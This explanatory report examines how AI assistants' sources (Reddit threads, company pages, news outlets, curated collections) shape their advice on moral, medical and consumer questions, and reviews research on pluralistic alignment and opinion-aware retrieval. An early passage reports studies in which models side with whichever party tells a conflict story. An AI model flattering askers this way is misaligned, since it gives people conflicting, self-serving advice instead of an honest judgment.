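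The models' verdicts are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on several versions of 2,939 posts from early 2025. Small changes, such as changing the location or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, which is close to the models' normal variation. Retelling the same events from another point of view altered 24.3%. The format of the request mattered even more, with only 35.7% of verdicts staying the same across three ways of asking.

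One of their changes, adding a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", made the models more likely to blame the poster. A retrieved thread full of critical comments might have a similar effect, though strangers' comments on someone else's quarrel are less specific than a report of what the poster's friends said.

Models also tend to side with whoever is asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a test by Cheng and colleagues in which models supported whichever party told the story in nearly half of the conflicts. An assistant that does this could tell one brother that he is right to demand repayment and the other that he is right to refuse. Its answers would depend more on the user's account than on any forum's values.

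All these studies measured the verdicts a model gives on its own, without retrieval. They don't show how far its stance would move if it first read a thread from r/AmItheAsshole.

### The experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether forum posts change an assistant's advice, researchers would put the same questions to the same assistant under three conditions:

- with search switched off;
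- with normal search;
- with search that excludes Reddit and other forums.

People who didn't know which condition an answer came from would record its stance. Suppose the assistant recommends insisting on repayment in 40% of answers without search, 65% with normal search and 50% when search excludes forums. Search would then have raised that share by 25 percentage points, 15 of which would depend on forums being available.

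The 15-point difference would measure the effect of forum pages relative to whatever replaced them. If banks' websites replaced them, part of the difference could come from the banks. Researchers could test this by removing the forum pages without replacing them in some trials. The experiment would also measure only the effect of retrieved pages, not the effect of what the model had learned from forums in training.

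A test of whether retrieved posts change the stance of an answer would need many answers, because assistants often retrieve different pages when someone repeats a question. Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 60% in the share of answers that take a given stance requires about 400 independent answers per condition. Researchers would need to score factual questions separately, against known answers, to avoid mistaking a gain in accuracy for a change in values.

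*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the first two conditions on factual questions, comparing models with and without web search on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Search improved accuracy only moderately, and the sources the models cited leaned strongly liberal. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles helped far more, which is unsurprising because each included the verdict.

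DeVerna and colleagues did not test search with forums excluded, and asked about facts rather than advice. For OpenAI, they had to compare an ordinary model with a separate search version, so the two may have differed in more than search.

No published study seems to have run all three conditions on questions of value. An AI company could easily do so because it controls which sites its assistant searches, and some may already have done it privately. Outsiders can imitate the experiment by giving a model fixed sets of pages with and without forum threads, but they would be testing their own selection of pages instead of the one users get.

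## Whose values enter when assistants cite other sources instead

When an assistant cites fewer forum threads, it relies more on other pages, whose writers also have values. A bank's guide to family loans comes from a lender, and a page praising a vacuum cleaner may come from its maker. When ChatGPT cited forums less in August 2026, companies' own websites gained the most citation share, ahead of regulators and other institutions. News and review sites lost share too.

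### ChatGPT's most-cited sites in 2025 and 2026

Ahrefs' rankings from September 2025 and November 2026 allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The marketing firm BuzzStream gives the 2025 figures as shares of citations to the 100 most-cited sites, while Ong uses the top 50 for 2026, so the percentages aren't comparable. Ratios between sites can still be compared because the total cancels out, so the table shows how many citations each site received for every 100 to Wikipedia.

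| Site | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 196 | 61 |
| Consumer Reports | Under 11 | 44 |
| Walmart | Under 11 | 41 |
| PubMed | Under 11 | 37 |
| PubMed Central | Under 11 | 31 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Under 11 | 29 |

The "under 11" entries follow from the order of the 2025 list. Forbes ranked fourth, with 11 citations for every 100 to Wikipedia, so every site below it had fewer.

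The sites that rose include a product tester, a retailer, two medical databases and a regulator. Forbes and Business Insider were in the top five in 2025, but no news publisher was in the top eight in November 2026.

Part of each gain may come from the drop in Wikipedia's presence in ChatGPT's answers, which Semrush put at about two-thirds in September 2025. That drop could explain the FDA's rise, but probably not all of Consumer Reports' fourfold gain.

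Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* reports that in January and February 2026, ChatGPT cited Reddit 91 times for every 100 times it cited Wikipedia. OpenAI's website came third, with 6.2% of all citations, so ChatGPT often referred its users to the company that makes it. This share is approximate because the list also counts servers that only supply images.

On August 8, 2026, ChatGPT began restricting many of its searches to named sites. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between August 1–7 and August 9–13 for the same set of brands. In the table, 1.00 means a kind of page kept its share of citations.

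| Kind of page | Share of citations afterward, relative to before |
|---|---|
| The brand's own pages | 1.80 |
| Institutions | 1.35 |
| Competitors' pages | 1.09 |
| Social media | 0.58 |
| Magazines and other editorial sites | 0.40 |
| Review platforms | 0.31 |
| Forums | 0.21 |

Brands' share of citations in ChatGPT's answers rose by 80%, but their own pages made up slightly less of what ChatGPT read than before (0.95 times the earlier share). The reading figures are less certain, because ChatGPT may have started to show more of its research. Searchable also tracks questions that matter to companies, and sellers' pages would presumably gain much less in answers to personal questions, such as one about a brother's debt.

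### Why the rankings don't prove substitution

A company's page replaces a forum thread only if ChatGPT cites the page for a question where it would otherwise have cited the thread. Rankings can't show this, because they also change when users ask different questions or an assistant adds more links.

Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports that in three industries, ChatGPT's citations to Reddit fell from 1,408 to 270 between August 9 and 16. Its citations to all sites rose by 64.5%, or roughly 47,000. The lost Reddit citations equal about 2% of that increase, so most of the additional citations can't have replaced a Reddit thread one for one.

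The sources that appear to gain citations also change from one episode to the next. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, PR Newswire, Forbes and Medium gained when Reddit and Wikipedia fell in September 2025. PR Newswire distributes press releases, so some of that gain went to text that companies had written about themselves. The following winter, Seer Interactive found Reddit and Wikipedia replacing lists of "best" and "top" products in citations.

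The best evidence that other sources replaced Reddit comes from its separate drop on August 14. Searchable found that ChatGPT's searches naming Reddit fell by only 25%, while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%, and concludes that ChatGPT had lost access to the pages. The number of sources per answer stayed at about 18.5, so other pages must have replaced the Reddit threads. Searchable couldn't determine which page replaced which thread.

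### Two ways to rate a news source

Audits of what assistants cite besides forums mostly examine news, which they rate in one of two ways.

The first relies on raters at Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, who assess an outlet's content, ownership and record of accuracy, then place it on a scale from left to right.

The second relies on the audience:

Audience skew = (share of readers on the right − share on the left) − (the same difference in the whole population)

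In an evenly balanced country, an outlet with 45% of its readers on the right and 28% on the left has a skew of +0.17. Neither method accounts for the particular article an assistant cited.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, used the first method. They sent 55,936 queries, mostly built from topics trending in the United States, to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the sources from each of the eight averaged below zero, so the leftward lean is not unique to AI.

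The averages leave out most of the cited domains. Media Bias/Fact Check rated 29% of the domains that ChatGPT cited and 9% of those in Bing's results, with the other products in between. A few sites also dominate the reliability scores. Wikipedia, with a score of −0.9 on a scale from −10 to +10, made up about a third of the rated citations. Bing scored highest, but 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which has a high rating, so its score is poor evidence that it finds more reliable sources.

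In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) used a version of the audience method, scoring outlets by whether US Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. He studied 366,087 citations in answers to real users between March and May 2025, and 9% of them led to news sites. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 0.8% from Google's and 1.2% from Perplexity's. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3%, and centrist outlets received nearly all the rest. Of the citations to outlets with a quality rating, between 90% and 96% went to highly rated ones.

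These labels depend heavily on who shares the links. Yang's method classes the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina as left-leaning because of the American voters who link to them. A preference for high-quality sources may also explain part of the imbalance, if raters give high marks to fewer right-leaning outlets. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers, Yang found no sign that users preferred one because of the politics or quality of its news sources, so their choices did little to correct the imbalance.

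### A rightward tilt in Iceland

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, found a tilt in the other direction. They tested a University of Iceland service that used Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum planned for August 29, 2026, on resuming membership talks. When the service searched the open web for answers to 287 questions, it cited Icelandic news outlets 153 times, and their average audience skew was +0.17. It never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

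This doesn't contradict the American results, because the audits cover different outlets and measure them from different political midpoints. An Icelandic newspaper could have readers to the right of the average Icelander, and an American rater could still place it left of center.

The Icelandic tilt was also fragile. Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions through the same model again a few days later, but asked for citations as a structured list. The skew fell to −0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations. If such a small change can remove a political tilt, the findings from an audit of one version of an assistant may not apply to the next.

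### A curated collection or the open web

The Icelandic service could also answer from a curated collection of about 670 articles, which its editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. The researchers asked it all 287 questions both ways. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the 574 answers.

| Reviewers' judgment | Curated collection | Open web |
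|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Had relevant sources, if it answered the question | 78% | 65% |
| Was publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The open web nearly always had something on the subject, often from sources the reviewers wouldn't endorse. Answers drawn from the curated collection were better when it covered the question, but it contained nothing about events after 2013. The model declined to answer most questions about those events, which is better than guessing but little use to a voter.

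The 6% and 35% aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated, but could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Web answers with flagged sources were about as readable and on topic as the others, so readers would have had trouble spotting them.

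Instructions alone did little to improve the sources. Adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants more control has to restrict the search itself, and Einarsson and colleagues warn that this gives editorial power to whoever maintains the list.

That power can have political effects even if the criteria are not political. The outlets the reviewers flagged included the only two cited outlets whose audiences leaned nationalist. Excluding them might well make the answers more accurate, but it would also remove voices from one side of the referendum debate. The researchers acknowledge that their reviewers may have held pro-EU views.

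### What forums offer

Forum members can report what happened after the purchase, the operation or the argument. A machine's owner knows things the manufacturer's laboratory tests may not show, such as which part broke in the third year and how the company handled the complaint. Most members also earn nothing from the reader's decision, which matters more when the alternative is a seller's own page. But some members promote products covertly, so this independence is less dependable than it looks.

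Forum threads also show disagreement. Readers can see the objection under a popular comment, whereas a company's help page normally gives only the company's position. An answer could cite five reputable pages that all take the same side, and as Einarsson and colleagues point out, checking each source separately would not reveal that they do.

On-Page.ai's *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations. Here's who actually took them* (2026) cites a study by the marketing firm Conductor of answers in which Reddit was the only source. These answers may show where forums are hardest for assistants to replace. About 70% were about buying or comparing products, and another 26% were informational, mostly troubleshooting. Reddit was never the only source for medical authority or financial definitions. The study covers the sources assistants used, which may not be the ones that would serve readers best.

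### What institutions offer

A hospital or newspaper can be held responsible for what it publishes. Readers know whom to complain to, and a serious error can lead to a lawsuit or get someone fired. A forum member who gives dangerous advice risks little more than downvotes. Institutions also employ people with training and access to evidence, and outsiders find it much harder to plant text on their sites than on a forum.

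The biggest advantage of institutional sources may be that institutions can correct them, as when a health agency replaces its guidance on a drug after new evidence appears. On Reddit, a wrong comment from 2016 can stay at the top of its thread because few people return to vote on it. But this advantage depends on institutions making updates, and the Icelandic collection had gone more than ten years without one.

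Accountable sources also answer to particular people or institutions, which may not share the reader's priorities. A company answers to its owners and a regulator to its government. Wikipedia is hard to place in this comparison because it requires sources and lets editors correct errors, but most of its editors are volunteers who write under pseudonyms, much like forum members.

### A medical question

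Suppose someone asks, "Can I stop taking my antidepressant now that I feel better?" How to stop safely is mostly a factual matter, and doctors and medical researchers have far better evidence on it than forum members do.

Government and hospital sources already appear most often in ChatGPT's health answers. BrightEdge's *ChatGPT's top five health sources are government and hospital* (2026) reports that in the week of August 23, the US National Institutes of Health appeared in answers to 43% of the health prompts BrightEdge tracked. The government site MedlinePlus appeared in 33%, the Mayo Clinic in 27% and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 18%.

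Official sources can be slow or subject to politics. Britain's guidance body, NICE, used to describe withdrawal symptoms from antidepressants as usually mild and over in about a week. In 2019 it acknowledged that some people have much longer and more severe symptoms, as patients had been reporting online for years. In November 2025, under new political leadership, the CDC changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, although many large studies have found no link.

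The best answer to this question would therefore base its instructions on clinical guidance, preferably from more than one country. It could use forum posts to describe what withdrawal feels like and what helped people through it, but not to estimate how common severe symptoms are.

### A consumer question

The question "Is this $900 washing machine worth the money?" calls for a different mix of sources. The maker's page is the right source for the machine's size and warranty, but a poor one for its faults. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests and takes no advertising, so its measurements deserve more trust. But owners' posts can show what fails after five years, which a laboratory test may miss.

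For a question like this, the changes of August 2026 mostly made answers worse. Sellers' pages gained citations, while forums and review platforms, which are more likely to mention faults, lost them. Losing some citations may have been an improvement, since many editorial "best washing machine" lists earn a commission on each sale.

Even with perfect test results, whether the machine is worth $900 would depend on the buyer's priorities. Someone who hates throwing things away may pay more for a machine that is easy to repair, while a tenant who expects to move next year may want the cheapest one that works. Owners often state such priorities in their posts, which helps readers tell whether they share them.

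### A moral question

Someone asks, "Should I forgive the $2,000 my brother owes me?" Official sources can cover whether forgiving the debt has tax consequences and how long the lender has to sue, but not whether to forgive it.

An assistant that relied only on banks and legal guides would probably recommend a written repayment plan, because that is what those sources cover. Its answer would treat the debt as a financial problem and leave out loyalty, though it would look neutral. Citing a bank's guide instead of a thread from r/relationship_advice would swap one set of values for another that is harder to notice.

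Some institutions, including churches, mosques and family counseling charities, take positions on forgiveness. They have thought about it for longer than most commenters, and they disagree with one another. Forum members add what it was like to forgive a sibling, or to refuse, and what they would do differently.

A good answer could draw on all of these, but ratings of reliability wouldn't help to decide how much space each view should get.

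## How answers could represent more than one set of values

An answer to "Should I forgive the $2,000 my brother owes me?" could set out several views, start from the asker's own values, or report how many people hold each view. All three approaches are forms of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with different values instead of averaging those values into one set. Researchers can already make retrieved posts match the balance of opinion on a forum more closely. But a forum's members are only part of the public, and no algorithm can determine whose opinions an answer should represent.

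The invented figures below show how views on the debt might differ between a survey, a forum and a search of that forum.

| Source | Forgive the whole debt | Accept half | Insist on full repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of adults | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All forum posts on the question | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Five posts found by an ordinary search | 0% | 20% | 80% |

### Presenting the range of reasonable views

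*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the three forms. One is Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic answer includes every reasonable response to a question. A response is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

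In the debt example, such an answer would explain the case for forgiving the debt, for accepting half and for insisting on full repayment. It would leave out "Take his car while he's at work", which few people would defend. The five posts from the ordinary search can't support this answer, because none of them favors forgiveness. The assistant would need at least one post for each position. It might also need sources outside the forum for views that members rarely express, such as the belief that there is a religious duty to release a relative from debt.

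Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, suggest two measures for such answers:

- Coverage = reasonable views in the answer ÷ all reasonable views
- Validity = reasonable views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

An answer that presents four views, including two of the three reasonable ones, has 67% coverage and 50% validity. Both measures are necessary because an assistant could reach full coverage by listing every view it can think of.

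A list of views can also create false balance by making a rare view look as common as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that the models of the time did this badly. They also set aside questions that have a correct answer. How long a lender has to sue is one such question, so an answer that presented two deadlines as two perspectives would be wrong. But their definition of "correct" is too loose, because it includes anything the overwhelming majority of people agree on, and nearly everyone can be wrong about a legal deadline.

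### Adapting to a stated perspective

In steerable pluralism, the model follows a value, a school of thought or a group's perspective that someone specifies. If the asker adds "Family comes first for me", the answer should start from that priority. It might discuss how to forgive the debt without inviting a request for another loan, and draw on posts by people who also put family first.

A model can change its answer a lot without representing the perspective well. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare it with evidence about the people concerned:

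Improvement = distance from the group's views before steering − distance after steering

Suppose a survey finds that 50% of people over 65 would forgive the debt. A model normally recommends forgiveness in 30% of its answers, and in 90% when told to answer as someone over 65. The instruction widens the gap between the model and the group from 20 percentage points to 40, an improvement of −20, because the model exaggerates how generous older people are.

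Forum posts can do little to correct such caricatures, because an assistant can rarely tell which comments come from people over 65. It can match a comment to a value more easily than to an age, since the comment may state the value outright. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues expect developers to exclude some, such as hate speech. An asker who hears only from people with the same priorities may also never encounter the argument that would have changed their mind.

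### Matching a population's opinions

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each response as often as a chosen population would. An assistant that applied this literally to the survey would tell 40 of every 100 users to forgive the debt, 20 to accept half and 40 to insist on full repayment, with chance deciding who got which advice. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population or trying out a survey, the main uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it is a strange way to advise anyone. An assistant could instead give everyone the same answer and report the proportions in it.

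Correct totals can hide large errors about the groups within them. Suppose half of a survey's respondents have lent money to a relative and half have borrowed it. If 20% of the lenders and 60% of the borrowers favor forgiveness, an answer that swapped the two percentages would still have the right total of 40%. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that researchers should check groups separately.

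An accurate record of opinion also does not show that the opinion is morally justified. The asker can learn from the survey how relatives might react, but not whether forgiving the debt is right. Majorities have often approved of practices that most people now consider cruel. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches a population will repeat the population's harmful views in proportion to how common they are, and suggest first limiting the responses to reasonable ones. Deciding which responses are reasonable is itself a moral judgment that someone has to make and defend.

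### Why training can't restore missing views

Several research groups have tried to make the models themselves more pluralistic. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that the usual instruction-following training makes models worse at reflecting varied judgments. His alternative, Spectrum Tuning, uses more than 40 datasets to train models to give varied responses and adapt to different people. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a small model to present several perspectives by itself.

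Developers can also preserve the disagreement among the people who rate a model's responses during training. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. Training on all the ratings reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

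These methods change how a model writes, but not which posts it receives. After the ordinary search in the example, even a pluralistic model would have no posts in favor of forgiveness to report. It could add that view from its training, which might be enough for an Overton-pluralistic answer, but it would still have no evidence that a fifth of the forum's posts favor forgiveness.

Agrawal and colleagues regard better training and better retrieval as complementary. Retrieving every view achieves little if the model then writes that "most people" agree.

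Separate searches for each perspective can often find posts that a single search misses. *MULTI3IR* (2026) describes a test of three retrievers that handle both text and images. Their top 20 results concentrated on one dominant perspective. The researchers could find the missing documents by searching for each perspective separately and merging the results. For the debt, an assistant could run one search for people who forgave a sibling, another for people who settled for half and a third for people who insisted on repayment. It would first have to identify these positions, and it would miss any view that nobody thought to search for.

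### Uncertainty to resolve and disagreement to preserve

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon built Opinion-Aware RAG, a retrieval system for opinions, and tested it in April 2026. Its design is based on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence can reduce it. Someone who doesn't know how long they have to sue their brother can look up the law. Aleatoric uncertainty, as the researchers use the term, comes from real differences between people. Reading a thousand more posts about forgiving a brother would give a better estimate of how many people hold each view, but they would still disagree.

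The two kinds of question therefore have different goals as a system reads more documents:

- For a question of fact, its estimate should narrow to the one true answer.
- For a question of opinion, its estimate should approach the distribution of opinions in the population.

A system built for facts is designed to narrow the range of answers, so on the question of the debt, it would remove disagreement that the asker has reason to hear about. A system built for opinions would instead preserve factual errors. If 60% of posts give the wrong deadline for suing, an answer that reflects the posts will favor that deadline.

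Many questions need both treatments. Agrawal and colleagues point out that even a search for parcel shipping rates can return sellers' complaints along with the official price list, and that a retriever based on similarity of meaning can't distinguish them. An assistant would have to separate the factual claims in a thread from the value judgments before deciding how to use either.

### A worked example of the Wasserstein distance

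To find out whether retrieved posts reflect a forum's opinions, researchers need to measure the gap between the distribution of opinions in the posts and the distribution in the forum. Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that opinions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Their scale has seven steps, from −30 for a strongly negative opinion to +30 for a strongly positive one. For the debt, let −30 mean forgiving all of it, 0 accepting half and +30 insisting on full repayment. On such a scale, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calculate the distance from running totals:

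Distance = 10 × the sum of the gaps between the two running totals

The 10 is the size of a step. The table compares all the forum's posts with the five posts from the ordinary search.

| Position | Running total, all forum posts | Running total, five retrieved posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| −20 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| −10 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| +10 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
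| +20 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| +30 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.2, so the distance is 12. Moving 20% of the opinions across the whole scale, from +30 to −30, gives the same result (0.2 × 60 = 12).

The measure accounts for the order of the positions. Suppose the search had returned two posts for accepting half and three for full repayment. Forgiveness would still be missing, but the distance would be only 6, because the misplaced 20% would have to move half as far. A measure that treated the positions as unrelated categories would score both searches the same. The Wasserstein distance suits opinions that lie along a line, but it needs a more complicated scale for views such as "Ask your parents to decide", which isn't between forgiveness and repayment.

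### How Opinion-Aware RAG indexes posts

An ordinary system indexes a post by its subject matter. Opinion-Aware RAG adds information about opinions before anyone searches:

1. A language model and, if necessary, human editors compile a list of things people have opinions about. For a forum of online sellers, the list had 98 entries, including topics such as the forum's moderators.
2. The language model reads each post and records the opinion on every listed topic, including how strong it is, what emotions it expresses and whether it rests on personal experience.
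3. It also estimates facts about the author, such as the size of their business and how long they have been selling.
4. The system splits a post that covers several topics into separate documents, each stored with its own opinion.

On a family forum, the post "I forgave my brother, but I'd never lend to a friend again" would become two documents, one about brothers and one about friends. Someone searching for advice about a brother would then be less likely to get a post whose overall tone came from its remarks about friends.

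Agrawal and colleagues tested the system on more than 10,000 documents from the seller forum and 6,256 reviews of three hotels, using 105 questions in total. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the opinions in each collection and those in the 20 documents retrieved for a question.

| Collection | Ordinary index | Opinion-aware index | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
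| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

The improvement for the forum is real but small, about 1.6 points on a scale where one step is 10. The researchers also chose topics that divided opinion, which probably made the gains larger than they would be for randomly chosen topics.

Some of the improvement may have come from finding more posts on the right subject. The share of retrieved forum documents that mentioned the topic rose from 24.8% to 35.4%, though nearly two-thirds still didn't. Splitting the posts also accounted for much of the improvement. Splitting alone produced a wider spread of sentiment than the full system when Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the opinions, but a narrower one when Mistral Large did.

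For the seller forum, five of the researchers' colleagues at Amazon also compared 48 pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced each answer. Asked which answer better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions", they preferred the opinion-aware one in 38 pairs (79.2%). Because of how the question was worded, the result is weak evidence of whether those answers were more useful. Nobody tested whether readers correctly understood how common each opinion was.

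The system also retrieved posts from fewer kinds of sellers. The documents retrieved for an average question covered 78.3% of business-size categories with the ordinary index, but only 68.1% with the new one. Coverage of experience levels fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the ordinary index found a wider range of authors partly by retrieving posts on other subjects. Among on-topic documents, the new index raised coverage of business sizes from 42.9% to 47.0% and of experience levels from 40.5% to 53.3%. But it also retrieved 43% more on-topic documents, and a larger set tends to cover more categories even if the selection is no fairer.

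### A perfect copy of a skewed forum

The central weakness of Opinion-Aware RAG is that it treats the collection of posts as the population. In the example, a system that matched the forum perfectly would retrieve one post for forgiveness, one for accepting half and three for full repayment. Its distance from the survey of adults would still be 12, half the ordinary search's distance of 24. The remaining error comes from the forum itself, so matching the forum more closely can't remove it.

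Matching the forum more closely can even make an answer less representative. If an ordinary search happened to return two posts for forgiveness, one for accepting half and two for full repayment, the selection would match the survey exactly. A system that adjusted the selection to match the forum would move it 12 points away from the survey.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if the collection is a biased sample. They also answer the objection that their system could amplify fringe views, saying it represents opinions in proportion to how common they are. But the system measures this by counting posts rather than people, so a campaigner who wrote a hundred comments would make an opinion seem more common, and moderators who removed a hundred comments expressing it would make it seem rarer.

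### Choosing a population

A system can instead select documents to match a chosen distribution. The method in *WARP* retrieves 200 candidates, then picks 20, normally adding at each step the document that brings the selection closest to that distribution. The distribution can come from the documents themselves or from an outside source, such as a survey. Thakur and colleagues describe it as an input and "not a claim about the true underlying population".

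In tests on a seller forum, hotel reviews and car reviews, the best-suited versions reduced the distance to the chosen distribution by 43%, 80% and 69%. The effect on the finished answers was less clear. When the model received five documents, a panel of five AI judges preferred one version's answers to those from ordinary retrieval in 51 of 59 decided comparisons and judged another 97 to be ties. An older method that simply spreads out the opinions won 54 of 61 decided comparisons. *WARP*'s advantage appeared when the researchers asked the judges specifically about proportions.

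Someone still has to choose whose opinions the distribution represents. For the brother's debt, it could be adults in the asker's country, people who have lent money to relatives, or the asker's religious community. Surveys of these groups might give different results, and no group is obviously the right choice. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general product like ChatGPT, and leave the question open.

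Developers face the same choice when they recruit people to rate responses for training. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same kinds of responses 18% less toxic than women did. A company that recruited mostly men could train a more permissive model without discussing how permissive it should be.

A developer can at least state whose values it chose to represent, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend. If an answer says "In a 2025 survey of American adults, 40% would forgive the debt" instead of "Many people would forgive the debt," a reader in Brazil can see that the figure describes other people.

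### Reweighting posts to match the public

An assistant can't weight posts the way pollsters weight survey responses, because made-up names hide which groups the writers belong to. A language model could guess the groups, as one does for sellers in Opinion-Aware RAG, but that paper uses the guesses only in aggregate and warns against drawing conclusions about individuals. A forum could ask members for their age and sex, but some would then stop writing about things they can discuss only under a made-up name. Weighting by age and sex also wouldn't correct the balance if people whose relatives never repaid a loan were more likely to post.

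An assistant could avoid the problem of identity by weighting opinions instead of authors. In the example, 40% of people in the survey would forgive the debt, compared with 20% on the forum, so each post in favor of forgiveness would have a weight of two. Posts for accepting half would have a weight of one, and those for full repayment would have a weight of two-thirds (40 ÷ 60).

This works only if someone has surveyed people on the question. Pollsters often ask about abortion or gun control, but seldom about a brother's debt. When a good survey exists, the assistant can take the proportions directly from it. The posts are then most useful for what the survey lacks, such as people's reasons and what happened after they forgave the debt or refused to.

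### Balancing evidence by stance

Another remedy gives each side a fixed number of documents, without reference to a population. Yang and colleagues tested it in the experiment that showed how strongly one-sided documents can tilt an answer. A small model labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral. The system then picks two documents for, two against and one neutral, searching down to rank 50 if one kind is missing.

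Before balancing, the average stance at the highest share of one-sided documents was +0.373 with supporting documents added and −0.325 with opposing ones, where 0 is neutral. Balancing alone produced most of the shift toward neutral, bringing these averages to +0.153 and +0.038. Adding an instruction to weigh both sides brought them to +0.024 and +0.019.

The method also seemed to improve answers when nobody had added one-sided documents. Another AI model's ratings for how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while its accuracy ratings barely changed. On a graphics processor, labeling the documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer.

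Selecting documents for varied wording was a poor substitute for selecting them for varied stance, since different arguments can support the same side. A standard method that avoids similar documents selected fewer of the added opposing documents than balancing did, yet its answers leaned further toward the opposing side (−0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing).

Fixed quotas can create false balance. In the example of the brother's debt, a quota of two posts for forgiveness, two for repayment and one in between would match the invented survey exactly, but only by luck. The quota would be the same if 95% of adults wanted full repayment. The result could be worse on a question of fact, since a quota would give the claim that vaccines cause autism as many places as the evidence against it. Balancing therefore suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, and an answer that uses it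 should include a note that the number of arguments doesn't reflect how many people accept them.

### Separate models for separate communities

A developer could also train a small model on each community's text and let a larger model consult them all. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, did this with six small models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and social media. The system can produce all three forms of pluralism:

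- To present a range of views, every small model comments on the question and the large model summarizes the comments.
- To adapt to a perspective, the large model picks the comment that fits it best and writes an answer from that.
- To match a population, the large model estimates the chance of each answer once for every comment. The system then averages the estimates, weighted by each community's share of the population.

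On average, the system covered 68.5% more of the relevant values than the methods it was compared with. Developers can also add a model for a neglected community without retraining the large model. When the researchers added a model of African cultures, the answers moved closer to survey results from Nigeria and Kenya. But the final answers reflected only 51.2% of the small models' comments.

The gains did not carry over to health. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on situations such as refusing a vaccination. For all eight standard chat models tested, asking the model to reflect diverse values covered more of those values than using the community models did. With ChatGPT, asking covered 32.2% of the values, while the community models covered 18.1%. Even the best combination covered only about 41%.

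The weights also depend on how developers draw the boundaries between communities. Suppose a model of a family forum gives forgiveness a 50% chance, and a model of a finance forum gives it 20%. With equal weights, the average is 35%. If the developer splits the finance forum into one model for savers and another for investors, and both still give forgiveness 20%, the average falls to 30%.

A community model's comments are imitations, which is another drawback for an answer about the debt. The model might write "I forgave my sister and never regretted it" in the style of a family forum, even though no member had that experience. Retrieved posts are better evidence because a reader can open them and see who replied.

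### Naming the community behind a claim

Labels can show readers where a view comes from without anyone having to choose a population. Reddit Answers already labels its quotations this way, but it does not label every claim in its own prose. Goyal and colleagues recommend that such systems make sources, their context and any disagreement easier to see.

A useful label for an answer about a debt might read: "From four threads in r/personalfinance, 2019–2024. Most commenters wanted full repayment; about a fifth would forgive the debt." The reader learns that the advice comes from people interested in personal finance, that some of it is old and that the commenters disagreed. The assistant can name the community without giving the poster's username, which matters if the post describes a gambling debt or a family quarrel.

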